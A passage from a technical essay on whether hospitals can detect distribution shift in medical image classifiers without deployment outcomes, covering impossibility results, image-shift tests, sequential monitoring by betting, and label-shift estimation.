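The same reasoning rules out every image-only test of invariance. Invariance holds under every covariate shift, so a valid test with a 5% false alarm rate must reject it at most 5% of the time under each one. If P(Y|X) has changed in a deployment population whose images could all have occurred in the source, some covariate shift produces exactly the same distribution of images. The test therefore rejects invariance at most 5% of the time in that population too. Likewise, a procedure that certified invariance 95% of the time under every covariate shift would also certify it 95% of the time in that population.

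### Garg and colleagues' proposition

A hospital might only want to know how accurate its classifier is in deployment. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, show that this is in general no easier than testing whether P(Y|X) has changed. Without further assumptions, deployment accuracy is identified if and only if P(X,Y) and Q(X) together determine a unique Q(Y|X) (Proposition 1).

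One direction is immediate. If only one Q(Y|X) is possible, anybody who knows it and Q(X) can calculate any classifier's error. For the other direction, suppose two conditionals are possible, Q and Q′, and they differ for some images that do occur in deployment. Build a classifier that calls an image healthy wherever Q gives the higher probability of illness, and ill wherever Q′ does. On every image where the two differ, this classifier is wrong more often under Q than under Q′. Its error rates therefore differ by

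Σₓ Q(x) · |Q(ill|x) − Q′(ill|x)|

which is above zero. The hospital's data are the same in both cases, so nothing in them can determine which error rate is the true one.

In the 31% example, illness is more probable in the outbreak than under the referrals for both kinds of image, so the construction produces a rule that classifies every patient as healthy. This rule is wrong for every ill patient, which is 30% of patients in the outbreak and 16% under the referrals. Its error rates differ by almost 14 percentage points, compared with 5 for the ordinary opaque/clear classifier.

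The proposition implies only that *some* classifier's accuracy is unidentified, so the accuracy of a particular classifier may still be identified. Garg and colleagues' illustration shows this, although they describe it differently. It reduces the image to a single number x. In the source, x follows one bell curve, φ₁, for healthy patients and another, φ₂, for ill ones, and a share α of patients are healthy. In deployment, x follows a mixture of the same two curves, with a share β from the first. That mixture could come from label shift, with β as the new share of healthy patients, or from covariate shift.

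Let the curves have means 0 and 2 and standard deviation 1, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.8. Under label shift, 20% of deployment patients are ill. Under covariate shift, P(ill|x) is the same as in the source, and averaging it over the deployment mixture gives about 33% ill. A rule that calls every patient healthy therefore has an error rate of 20% under label shift and about 33% under covariate shift.

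Garg and colleagues state that the two explanations give different error rates for every classifier. That is too strong, and it comes from a wrong sign in the last line of their derivation. With the sign corrected, the covariate-shift error minus the label-shift error is

(α − β) · [∫ w(x) dx over x called ill − ∫ w(x) dx over x called healthy], where w(x) = φ₁(x)φ₂(x)/P(x)

The difference is zero when the rule splits the weight w evenly. In the numerical example, a rule that calls patients ill above the midpoint, x = 1, does this and misclassifies 16% of patients in either case. The proposition still holds because it needs only one classifier for which the answers differ.

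As a corollary, they state that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. A method that estimates accuracy correctly for the outbreak must be wrong for the referrals, because it receives the same input in both cases and so gives the same estimate. They say the method they propose in the same paper must also fail on some shifts.

The problem remains when a classifier reports its uncertainty. Some classifiers return a *prediction set*, a list of plausible diagnoses designed to include the correct one for most patients with each diagnosis. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that two deployment populations can have identical observable data but need different lists, and that a rule safe for both must then return needlessly long lists in one of them.

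In the 31% example, suppose the lists must include "ill" for at least 85% of ill patients. In the referral case, it is enough to list "ill" for every opaque image, since about 90% of ill patients have one. In the outbreak only 80% do, so the hospital must also list "ill" for a quarter of the clear images. A hospital that can't tell the two cases apart has to do this in both, and in the referral case about 17% of all patients then get an unnecessary "ill". Listing every diagnosis for every patient would always meet the requirement, but it would give the doctor no information.

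### The impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) concerns using outcomes from one population to learn a predictor for another, not testing whether P(Y|X) is unchanged. Papers on this subject often cite it for the claim that no method works without deployment outcomes, but its theorems are narrower than that.

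In their setting the outcome is binary. A learning algorithm receives source cases with outcomes and deployment inputs without them, and it competes with the best rule in some fixed class, such as all rules of the form "positive if x is below t". Besides covariate shift, they consider two assumptions:

- **Similar inputs:** the two populations give nearly the same probability to every region on which two rules in the class disagree.
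- **A good shared rule:** some single rule in the class has a low error in both populations.

They prove that covariate shift does not guarantee success when combined with either similar inputs or a good shared rule alone. For each pair of conditions, however strict the second, there are source and deployment inputs such that, for every algorithm and sample size, some labelling meets both conditions and makes the algorithm err on at least half of the deployment cases with probability at least one half. By an earlier result, similar inputs and a good shared rule together are enough, with or without covariate shift. But from images, the hospital can check only whether the inputs are similar. Whether a good shared rule exists depends on deployment outcomes.

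In the proof for similar inputs, the possible images are numbered along a line. The source contains only odd-numbered images, all negative, and deployment contains only even-numbered ones. A threshold rule can hardly separate odd from even, so by this measure the inputs are very similar. The even-numbered images might all be positive or all negative. Since no image occurs in both populations, covariate shift holds either way. The algorithm receives the same data in both cases, and every prediction that is wrong in one is right in the other. Its two error rates therefore add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or more.

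Invariance holds in both theorems, and the failures come from a lack of support overlap. Ben-David and colleagues remark that giving the missing images a very small probability in the source would not change the phenomenon. That is right for an archive of any given size, but a large enough archive would contain those images with their outcomes. This is consistent with Garg and colleagues, who require the deployment images to lie within the source support before they call Q(Y|X) identified under covariate shift. The theorems give a hospital that assumes invariance reason for caution if its overlap is poor, but they have little bearing on a hospital with good overlap that doubts invariance.

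*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, a follow-up by Ben-David and Urner, shows that even under very strong assumptions, the number of cases needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. It also describes settings where most of those cases can be unlabelled deployment inputs, so these inputs are useful once the assumptions hold.

The 2010 paper gives a pair of examples that bear more directly on whether invariance can be confirmed. Let x run from 0 to 1, with source images spread evenly across that range. Source outcomes are negative between 0.7 and 0.9 and positive everywhere else. All deployment images lie between 0.9 and 1, within the source support. The best threshold rule on the source predicts positive below 0.7 and negative above it, so it classifies every deployment image as negative. Importance weighting counts only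 the source cases between 0.9 and 1, which are all positive, so it produces a rule that classifies every deployment image as positive.

If invariance holds, the deployment outcomes are all positive, so the weighted rule is always right and the unweighted rule is always wrong. In the second example, the deployment outcomes are all negative, so the results are reversed. The source data and the deployment images are the same in both cases, so the hospital cannot tell whether weighting made its model more or less accurate.

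*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a more recent idea, "testable learning", which lets the algorithm reject a deployment sample instead of returning a predictor. Rejecting is sensible when the images look unfamiliar, but an algorithm must reject equally often in both of these examples.

### Images can refute label shift but not covariate shift

Covariate shift and label shift each identify Q(Y|X) under suitable conditions, but only label shift constrains the distribution of images, Q(X). Within the source support, any Q(X) can be multiplied by the source P(Y|X) to give a valid joint distribution, so every possible set of deployment images there is compatible with an unchanged P(Y|X). Images therefore can't refute the covariate shift assumption, and their compatibility with it is not evidence that it holds.

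Label shift does restrict the images. Under label shift the deployment images are a mixture of the source's ill and healthy images:

Q(X) = π · P(X|ill) + (1 − π) · P(X|healthy)

In the running example, the share of opaque images must therefore lie between 10% (if nobody is ill) and 80% (if everybody is). A hospital where only 5% of images are opaque could rule out label shift.

Under label shift, finer image categories restrict Q(X) more. Opaque images can again be split into dense and faint ones. In the source, 40% of ill patients have dense opacities and 40% have faint ones, compared with about 1% and 9% of healthy patients. If 31% of deployment images are opaque, label shift requires a prevalence of 30%, which implies about 128 dense and 182 faint images per 1,000. A hospital that instead finds 50 dense and 260 faint images per 1,000 has evidence against label shift, and a formal test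 can quantify the false alarm rate and power of this check. Both mixes are compatible with covariate shift.

Finding 128 dense and 182 faint images would not prove label shift, since a covariate shift can also produce that mix. Label shift would still deserve somewhat more credit than an untested assumption, because it could have failed the test. Rejecting label shift, however, would not show that the shift is covariate, because concept shift can produce any set of images.

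If the hospital has other grounds for assuming label shift, in which P(X|Y) stays fixed, images can show whether P(Y|X) has changed. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) uses the fact that when P(X|Y) is fixed, any change in P(X) must come from a change in P(Y). In the running example, a change in P(Y) also changes P(Y|X), so a changed share of opaque images would refute invariance and an unchanged share would confirm it. Inferring an unchanged P(Y) from an unchanged P(X) also requires that different outcomes produce different image distributions. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) states this requirement as linear independence, meaning that no outcome's image distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. Even when this requirement is met, images can confirm that P(Y|X) is unchanged only if the hospital already accepts that P(X|Y) is unchanged.

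### The objection that real shifts are not adversarial

Impossibility proofs often rely on contrived cases, and the example of odd and even images is one. A practitioner could reasonably answer that real outcomes are not chosen to make a classifier fail, and that most real shifts are mild.

The 31% example doesn't require an adversary. Outbreaks, new referral patterns and faulty detectors all happen in hospitals, and Garg and colleagues' proof requires only that two possibilities remain open. "Real shifts are not adversarial" is an additional assumption about Q(Y|X). It may well be true, but as stated it is too vague to identify Q(Y|X). To do that, it would have to exclude every conditional but one for the observed Q(X). In the running example, this means fixing both P(ill|opaque) and P(ill|clear), because the images determine neither. Assuming that the shift is mild narrows each to a range,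 whose width depends on what "mild" means.

Researchers have proposed several assumptions that are weaker than pure label shift but still precise enough to work with. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) allows the change in prevalence to vary with a recorded variable Z, such as age, but requires P(X|Y,Z) to stay fixed. If Z is age, this is label shift within each age group, so the hospital can estimate each group's prevalence from its images. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* proposes sparse joint shift, which allows the outcome and a few input features to change together, provided the remaining features keep their conditional distribution. This assumption suits tabular data better than X-rays, because a new scanner can change every pixel at once.

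*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) comes closest to making the practitioner's objection exact. It looks for a *critic*, an alternative model that agrees with the classifier on source images and disagrees with it as much as possible on deployment images. The assumption is that the true outcomes are no worse for the classifier than the critic is. More precisely, the classifier's error must not rise between source and deployment by more than its disagreement with the critic does. It follows that

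deployment error ≤ source error + (disagreement with critic in deployment − disagreement with critic in source)

This gives an upper limit on the error, not its value. The method also assumes that a single true labelling rule applies in both populations. That means P(Y|X) is assumed unchanged for any image that occurs in both, so the bound can't be evidence that it is unchanged. With the faulty detector, the same opaque image means different things before and after the fault, so no single rule describes both.

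One could also state the objection as odds. Suppose four out of five past rises like this one were outbreaks and one was a change in referrals. The expected error rate is then 0.8 × 13% + 0.2 × 18%, or 14%. That is a reasonable figure for planning, even though the actual error rate will be 13% or 18%. More images won't change the odds if both causes were equally likely to produce this particular Q(X). The hospital can learn the odds only from earlier episodes in which somebody obtained the outcomes.

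## Testing whether the images have changed

Deployment images can show whether P(X) has changed, but they cannot confirm that P(Y|X) is unchanged. The null hypothesis is that source and deployment images come from the same distribution, Q(X) = P(X). To test it, software reduces each image to a short list of numbers, computes a statistic of how much the two sets of lists differ, and converts it into a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two distributions were the same. The hospital rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below its chosen false alarm rate.

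Most tests compare either features from a neural network, called the encoder, or the output probabilities of the hospital's existing classifier. Comparing raw pixels works less well because an X-ray has millions of them, and ordinary variation between patients tends to hide a systematic change.

### From numbers to a p-value

The **maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD) compares how similar images are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. A function called a kernel scores the similarity of two feature vectors. A common choice is k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/σ), which equals 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. The constant σ, often the median distance between images, sets how quickly it falls. For m source vectors z and n deployment vectors z′, the usual estimate is

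MMD² = [1/(m(m−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) + [1/(n(n−1))] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(z′ᵢ, z′ⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σᵢ,ⱼ k(zᵢ, z′ⱼ)

The first two terms are the average similarity between two source images and between two deployment images. The last term subtracts twice the average similarity between a source image and a deployment image. If the features have the same distribution in both populations, the terms cancel on average.

In the running example, suppose two X-rays of the same type have similarity 1, and an opaque and a clear one have similarity 0.4. If p and q are the shares of opaque images in source and deployment, the expected value of the estimate is 1.2 × (p − q)². This value is zero when the shares are equal and 0.0077 when the share rises from 17% to 25%.

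An MMD value like 0.0077 means little by itself, so a permutation test converts it to a p-value. The software pools all the images, randomly splits them into two sets of the original sizes and recomputes the MMD, repeating the split perhaps 999 times. If 20 of the recomputed values are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 21/1,000, or 0.021, because the real value is counted too.

The **Kolmogorov-Smirnov test** works on one number at a time, such as the probability of pneumonia that a classifier gives to each image. Its statistic is

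D = maxₛ |F(s) − G(s)|

where F(s) and G(s) are the shares of source and deployment images with scores of s or lower. If 83% of source images but only 66% of deployment images score below 0.3, D is at least 0.17. With 2,000 source images and 250 deployment images, a D above about 0.09 gives a p-value below 0.05.

A classifier with five classes produces five such scores, so testing each one gives five chances of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false alarm rate by the number of tests, so an alarm requires at least one of the five p-values to be below 0.01, which raises the threshold for D to about 0.11. This keeps the overall rate at 5% or less however the scores are related, but it can be stricter than necessary. With two classes, for example, the probabilities sum to one, so both tests give the same p-value and the correction only reduces power.

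A third option is to train a new network, the **domain classifier**, to distinguish source images from deployment images. The software trains it on half of the images and tests it on the other half. If the two populations are the same, the classifier can do no better than chance, so with equal numbers of source and deployment images, an accuracy well above 50% is evidence of a change. With 500 held-out images, an accuracy of about 55% is enough to reject the hypothesis that the populations are the same.

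The domain classifier can be used to detect a change even if it misclassifies many individual images. If the share of opaque images doubles from 17% to 34%, a classifier that only distinguishes opaque images from clear ones does best by assigning opaque images to deployment and clear ones to the source. This is correct 58.5% of the time, and a few hundred held-out images are usually enough to distinguish that accuracy from chance.

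### Comparing the tests

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the standard comparison of these tests. It uses MNIST and CIFAR-10, collections of small images of digits and everyday objects, and alters the test images in ten ways. The alterations include adding noise, rotating images and removing images from one class, and they affect 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images. The paper runs each test on samples of 10 to 10,000 altered images, with five random splits of the data. The table gives the share of shifts that some of the tests detected at a 5% false alarm rate.

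| Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov on classifier outputs | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | not run |
| MMD on raw pixels | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The test on an ordinary classifier's outputs, which a hospital already has, did best overall, but its detection rate varied widely with the type and size of the shift. It detected over half of large shifts with 20 images but needed 10,000 to detect over half of small ones. With 10,000 images, it detected only 10% of cases of slight noise. When images were removed from one class, it detected 40% of cases with 1,000 images. The tests also found a difference between MNIST's own training and test images that did not harm the classifier: the sixes are shaped slightly differently in the two sets.

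In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) ran a similar comparison on 130,486 photographs of the retina from a Californian screening service. They trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale. The network's sensitivity for cases that need a referral ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups, so a change in the mix of patients could considerably change its overall sensitivity. They then simulated deployment populations made up entirely of one group, such as women or patients with other eye diseases.

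The domain classifier did best here. With 500 training images from each population and 500 more to test on, it detected every shift towards lower image quality and every shift towards patients with other eye diseases. The output test did equally well on the other eye diseases, which plausibly affect the grades, but was worse than the classifier at detecting most other shifts. An MMD test with a trained kernel was much worse at detecting shifts in image quality.

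The two studies disagree about the domain classifier partly because they count images differently. Rabanser and colleagues split one small sample between training the classifier and running the test, so a sample of 100 left 50 for each. Koch and colleagues used a separate training set and reported the number of test images. A hospital has to collect both training and test images to use a domain classifier. The output test needs no training images from deployment, so a hospital can run it soon after a suspected change, before it has enough images to train a domain classifier.

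The shift in patient sex was the hardest to detect. The source population was about 60% female and the simulated deployment population was entirely female, yet only the domain classifier detected the change. With 30,000 training images from each population, it did so 79% of the time, but with 1,000 its detection rate was close to the 5% expected from false alarms alone. Human experts cannot tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, so the network had to learn a very faint pattern. A manufacturer with customers in many countries might collect 30,000 deployment images quickly, but a single clinic could take years.

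### Why the encoder matters

No test can detect a change that its encoder removes. In the earlier example where dense opacities replaced faint ones, a test that received only "opaque" or "clear" would miss the change, but one that received "dense", "faint" or "clear" would easily detect it.

Rabanser and colleagues knew that reducing an image to a few numbers can hide a shift, but speculated that this "may be exceedingly unlikely" unless someone contrived it. Roschewitz and colleagues later found that it happens with an ordinary shift. They compared output tests with feature tests on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs. For each simulated shift, they drew a new reference set and a new shifted test set 200 times and recorded how often each test detected a shift.

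The chest X-ray experiments used 2,000 reference images and 100 to 1,000 test images. The retinal photograph experiments used 1,000 reference images and the same range of test images. The four images in a mammography exam belong together, so the mammography experiments sampled whole exams, with 1,000 for reference and 50 to 250 for the test. The output test was the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with a Bonferroni correction. The feature test used the MMD on 32 numbers per image, which give the image's position along the main directions of variation in an encoder's features.

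Output tests were clearly better than feature tests at detecting changes in prevalence, and the feature tests found fewer than half of these changes on average. This makes sense because more pneumonia produces more high pneumonia scores, while general features also reflect body size, positioning and many other things that stay the same. But when the share of women among chest X-ray patients changed, the output tests detected under 5% of the shifts, no better than a test that ignores the images and rejects at random 5% of the time. With 250 exams, the output test detected only 25% of changes in the mix of mammography scanners.

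The feature tests worked better with self-supervised encoders than with encoders trained to classify. Self-supervised encoders learn from unlabelled images, in this case mostly by learning to match two altered copies of the same image. With these encoders, the MMD test detected on average 85% of the changes in sex mix with 250 X-rays and all of them with 1,000. In one of the two X-ray datasets, neither the pneumonia model's own encoder nor one trained to classify everyday photographs could detect a fall in the share of women from 44% to 25%, even with the largest test sets.

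The likely reason is that a network trained to recognise pneumonia can discard details that do not help with that task. Telling one image apart from many others requires more detail, some of which happens to differ between women and men. The detail need not be medical, since a self-supervised encoder trained only on everyday photographs worked about as well as those trained on medical images, and sometimes better. Self-supervised encoders may also miss some changes. For example, if the altered copies differ in brightness, the encoder learns to ignore brightness and may then be poor at detecting a scanner that makes every image brighter.

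The size of the network also affects detection. In Koch and colleagues' experiments, a 50-layer domain classifier trained on 1,000 images detected every shift in image quality with 500 test images, but a network with four convolutional layers detected only 18% of them.

Because output tests and feature tests have different weaknesses, Roschewitz and colleagues combined them, applying a Bonferroni correction across all the p-values. With 1,000 test images, the combined test detected nearly every shift they tried more than 80% of the time. They use it as the first stage of a procedure for telling types of shift apart.

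False alarm rates stayed near 5%, except for the output test on mammograms, where they were somewhat higher. A likely cause is that the four images in an exam resemble one another, while the standard Kolmogorov-Smirnov p-value assumes independent images. If all four scores were identical, the 1,000 images from 250 exams would provide only as much information as 250 independent images. Roschewitz and colleagues instead attribute the higher rates to chance differences between small test sets drawn from very unbalanced classes, which seems less likely because a valid test already allows for chance differences. Similar images of the same patient cause the same problem in any hospital that X-rays some patients every day. Keeping one image per patient avoids it, as does shuffling whole patients in a permutation test.

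### Monitoring a stream of images

All the tests so far compare two fixed sets, but a hospital receives images continuously and may want to test every week. If nothing changes, the weekly batches are independent and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Retesting a growing sample each week doesn't solve the problem, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) notes that the guarantee of a permutation MMD test applies to a fixed sample size.

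A Bonferroni correction for 52 weekly tests would require a p-value below 0.001 each week, which reduces power, and it would cover only one year. Recent methods use betting instead. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets on each new image before it arrives, at odds that are fair if P(X) has not changed. Nobody can expect to profit from fair bets, so a large gain is evidence of a change. By Ville's inequality, if P(X) has not changed, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the betting continues. To keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, the hospital raises the alarm when wealth reaches 20.

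In the opaque/clear example, a bet that opaque images have become more common multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.83 for each opaque image and by 0.83 for each clear one. With 17% opaque images, the average multiplier is 0.17 × 1.83 + 0.83 × 0.83 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the share of opaque images doubles to 34%, wealth grows by about 8.6% per image in the long run and typically reaches 20 after about 36 images.

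The gambler does much worse if the change comes late. Although the average multiplier is 1 before the change, a typical gambler loses about 5% of their wealth per image, because the rare wins do not make up for the many small losses when the multipliers compound. After 100 ordinary images, wealth has typically fallen to 0.006. Reaching 20 then takes about 100 changed images instead of 36.

*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) divides the initial unit of money among many gamblers who start at different times, so the one who starts just after the change has lost nothing. The detection delay then grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change, and the paper proves that no method with this kind of guarantee can do fundamentally better. In a test on everyday photographs, the score was a classifier's uncertainty about each image. After 8,000 normal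 photographs, the method typically needed 51 corrupted ones to raise an alarm, compared with 245 for an earlier betting method.

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, deal with a different difficulty, which is that nobody knows in advance what change to bet on. In their method, the gambler learns from the images so far. Before each image arrives, the software guesses when a change might have happened and trains a simple classifier, f, to tell images before that point from images after it. The gambler wins if the new image looks more like the later ones than ordinary images do. The return on the bet is

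r = f(new image) − average of f over a calibration set of ordinary images

The calibration images must play no part in choosing f, or the bet would no longer be close to fair. After each image the software updates the total wealth M:

M(new) = (1 + M(old)) · (1 + λr)

Here λ is the size of the bet, which they fix at 0.5. The extra 1 is the money a new gambler starts with at each image, so that past losses do not delay later detection. The alarm sounds when M reaches 1/α.

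This method has a weaker guarantee than Ville's inequality because new money keeps arriving. With fair bets, expected wealth cannot exceed the expected amount paid in, which is one unit per image. Wealth is at least 1/α when the alarm sounds, so on average at least 1/α images must have arrived by then. The average wait for a false alarm is called the **average run length**. A false alarm will probably come eventually. Under Ville's inequality, a threshold of 20 limited the chance of ever having a false alarm to 5%, but here it only guarantees an average run length of at least 20 images. A hospital that takes 100 X-rays a day and accepts one false alarm a year would need a threshold of 36,500.

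The guarantee also holds exactly only as the calibration set becomes very large. In simulations with no change, the average run length was at or above its target in nearly every setting. It fell short with the smallest calibration set (10 observations) and the highest target (10,000). Zhou and colleagues therefore used 30 calibration images in their experiments.

The image experiments used photographs of seabirds. Each stream had 50 ordinary images followed by up to 300 from a changed population. In the changed population, either the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, or the share with white crowns rose from 30% to 95%. One version of the gambler learned from general image features. Another used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether the bird has a yellow beak, and bet on the answers.

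For both changes, a combination of these two gamblers was the fastest, and the question-based gambler came second. Fixed-direction monitors were slower on white crowns, even one that the team had aimed at "a photo of a bird with a white crown". On yellow bills, the correctly aimed fixed monitor was about as fast as the gambler that used image features. These results are encouraging for large changes that a person could name on sight. The experiments did not include medical images, and a faint change like the sex shift in retinal photographs would be much harder to detect.

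The size of the reference set also limits how reliably monitoring can detect a change. An endless stream of deployment images would reveal Q(X) in full, but the hospital would still know P(X) only through its reference images. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (Kuang and Xia, 2026) considers tests that keep their lifetime false alarm rate whatever the distribution of the scores. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve whose mean moves by half a standard deviation. The paper's formula implies that with 20 reference images and a 5% false alarm rate, no such test can detect the change more than about 72% of the time, however long it runs. This limit rarely matters with an archive of thousands of images, but it does for a newly installed scanner with few reference images.

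A badly chosen bet can miss a change. A gambler who bets that scores have gone up or down gains nothing if the scores spread out equally in both directions. In simulations of three such changes, this gambler almost never detected the change within 1,000 observations, while one who bet on the spread nearly always did.

Betting methods usually assume that images are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Hospital images violate this assumption because weekend patients differ from weekday patients and more patients have coughs in winter. An alarm may then be correct but reflect only the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. A reference set that covers a whole year doesn't fully solve this, since any single weekend still differs from the yearly average. Comparing weekends with earlier weekends would help, but it would leave fewer reference images for each comparison.

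### What a result says about P(Y|X)

If a test rejects, P(X) has changed, unless the result is a false alarm or the images were not independent. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that without outcomes one can detect only shifts in which P(X) changes, whether or not P(Y|X) changes too. The rejection looks the same in both cases, as it would for the outbreak, the new referrals and the faulty detector in the earlier example.

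If a test does not reject, the images may still have changed in ways it cannot detect, or could not detect with the images available. Suppose 170 of 1,000 deployment images are opaque. A 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 15% to 19%, so the hospital can rule out a large change in that share. The interval gives no information about the mix of dense and faint opacities, or about P(ill|opaque). Whether or not it rejects, a test for change in the images does not test whether P(Y|X) is unchanged.

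The test result can still be weak evidence about P(Y|X) if the hospital knows how often changes in the images and in P(Y|X) occur together. Suppose P(Y|X) changes in 10% of months, and the image test rejects in 60% of those months and 20% of the others. After a rejection, the probability that P(Y|X) has changed is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.18), or 25%. After a non-rejection, it is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.72), or about 5%. The 60% and 20% have to come from past months with known outcomes, and they depend on the cause of the change. For example, a new reporting guideline leaves the images as they were, so the test rejects equally often with or without it, and the probability of this change stays at 10% whatever the result.

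## Telling label shift from other shifts without outcomes

A hospital that finds its images have changed must choose a remedy, and label shift and covariate shift need different ones. Of the two, it can test only label shift, because label shift requires the deployment images to be a mixture of the source's ill and healthy images. The source archive supplies both distributions, so the only unknown is the new prevalence, π. The hospital can find the π that best fits the deployment images and then check whether the fit is good enough.

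### Estimating prevalence from predictions

Lipton and colleagues estimate π with a method they call **black-box shift estimation**, which uses only the classifier's predictions. The classifier sees nothing but the image. If ill patients' images look the way they did before, it must call the same share of them ill as before, and the same goes for healthy patients. Under label shift the predictions in deployment therefore satisfy

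Q(predict i) = Σⱼ P(predict i | outcome j) · Q(outcome j) = Σⱼ P(predict i, outcome j) · wⱼ

where wⱼ = Q(outcome j)/P(outcome j) is the factor by which outcome j has become more common. The probabilities P(predict i, outcome j) make up the confusion matrix, which the hospital can estimate from source cases that it kept out of training. In the running example, where the classifier calls opaque images ill, the equations are:

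- 0.08 · w(ill) + 0.09 · w(healthy) = Q(predict ill)
- 0.02 · w(ill) + 0.81 · w(healthy) = Q(predict healthy)

If 31% of deployment images are opaque, the right-hand sides are 0.31 and 0.69, and the solution is w(ill) = 3 and w(healthy) = 0.78. The source prevalence was 10%, so the new prevalence is 3 × 10% = 30%.

The classifier can be inaccurate or badly calibrated as long as its confusion matrix is invertible. With two outcomes, it only has to call ill and healthy patients ill at different rates. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise, because the method divides the sampling error by the gap between those two rates. In the example the gap is 70 percentage points, and 1,000 deployment images give a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 34%, ignoring error in the source figures. If the classifier instead called 50% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones ill, a gap of 10 points,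 the interval would run from 0% to about 60%. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used the same correction for screening tests in 1966.

Now suppose only 5% of the images are opaque. The equation 0.80π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.05 gives π = −7%, which is impossible, so either the assumption of pure label shift is wrong or the low share is due to chance. How plausible chance is depends on the number of images. If nobody were ill, 100 images would include five or fewer opaque ones about 6% of the time, but 1,000 images would practically never include 50 or fewer.

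Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining a model, because a negative weight would reward the model for its mistakes. This makes sense for training, but if a hospital's software reports only the result after this step, staff would see "prevalence 0%" and miss the negative weight, which is evidence that label shift is the wrong assumption.

### Why a yes-or-no prediction makes a weak test

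With a yes-or-no prediction, an impossible prevalence is the only possible evidence against label shift. If the share of opaque images is between 10% and 80%, some prevalence fits it perfectly, whatever kind of shift occurred. With more diagnoses, the equations still always have exactly one solution if there are as many possible predictions as outcomes and the matrix is invertible. The prevalences in that solution always add up to 100%, so only a negative one can refute label shift.

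Distinguishing more kinds of image adds equations but no unknowns. At the earlier hospital with 50 dense and 260 faint opacities per 1,000 images, the dense ones imply a prevalence of 10% and the faint ones 55%. No single prevalence fits both, even though the combined opacity share of 31% exactly fitted a prevalence of 30%.

With fewer kinds of image than outcomes, the images don't even determine the prevalences. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (Lee, Ma and Zhao, 2023) gives an example with three outcomes and a single yes-or-no feature. The first outcome could account for anything from 0% to 18% of deployment cases, and the other two could adjust so that the distribution of the feature stayed the same. Label shift holds throughout, so the only problem is that X contains too little information.

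### Goodness-of-fit tests

Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, turn the mixture restriction into a formal test. They reduce each case to one continuous score, such as the predicted probability of illness, and compute

T = min over π of the distance between [π · F(ill) + (1 − π) · F(healthy)] and G

F(ill) and F(healthy) are the cumulative distributions of source scores for each outcome, and G is the distribution of deployment scores. The distance can be the largest gap between the two curves, as in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. To find how large T gets by chance, the software estimates smooth score distributions from the source, simulates many datasets in which label shift holds at the estimated prevalence, and computes T for each. The p-value is the share of simulated values at least as large as the observed T.

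The same calculation works for the three kinds of X-ray if they are ordered clear, faint, dense. With 50 dense and 260 faint images per 1,000, the best-fitting prevalence is about 23%, which still leaves a gap of 0.05. With 1,000 deployment images and a very large source archive, chance would produce a gap above 0.01 only about 5% of the time, so the test would clearly reject label shift.

Vaz and colleagues also show when their test fails. In one simulation, the source scores follow bell curves with mean 0 for healthy cases and mean 2 for ill ones. In deployment, the prevalence rises from 20% to 60%, and the mean healthy score moves to a new value, γ. The test usually detects this move, but its power is lowest when γ is 2, because healthy and ill cases then have the same score distribution and the deployment scores fit a prevalence of 100%. In the running example, if a detector clouded healthy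 patients' X-rays until 80% of them were opaque, the mixture would fit perfectly at 100% ill, even though the real prevalence was still 10%.

Lipton and colleagues sketched another test of the assumption in an appendix the same year, although Vaz and colleagues knew of no other. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the source cases by the estimated factors wⱼ and measuring the MMD between the weighted source images and the deployment images. If label shift is a good approximation, the MMD should be about as small as sampling error alone would make it. The test can use a whole feature vector, so it can detect changes that a single score would miss, but the appendix doesn't explain how to get a p-value. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) offers separate tests for changes in P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X). It assumes outcomes are available in both datasets, so a hospital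 without deployment outcomes could run only the test for P(X).

### A procedure for naming the shift

Roschewitz and colleagues build a similar check into a procedure that names the type of shift in medical images:

1. Run the combined test on model outputs and image features. If it doesn't reject, the verdict is "no shift".
2. Estimate the deployment prevalence from the model's output probabilities, assuming label shift.
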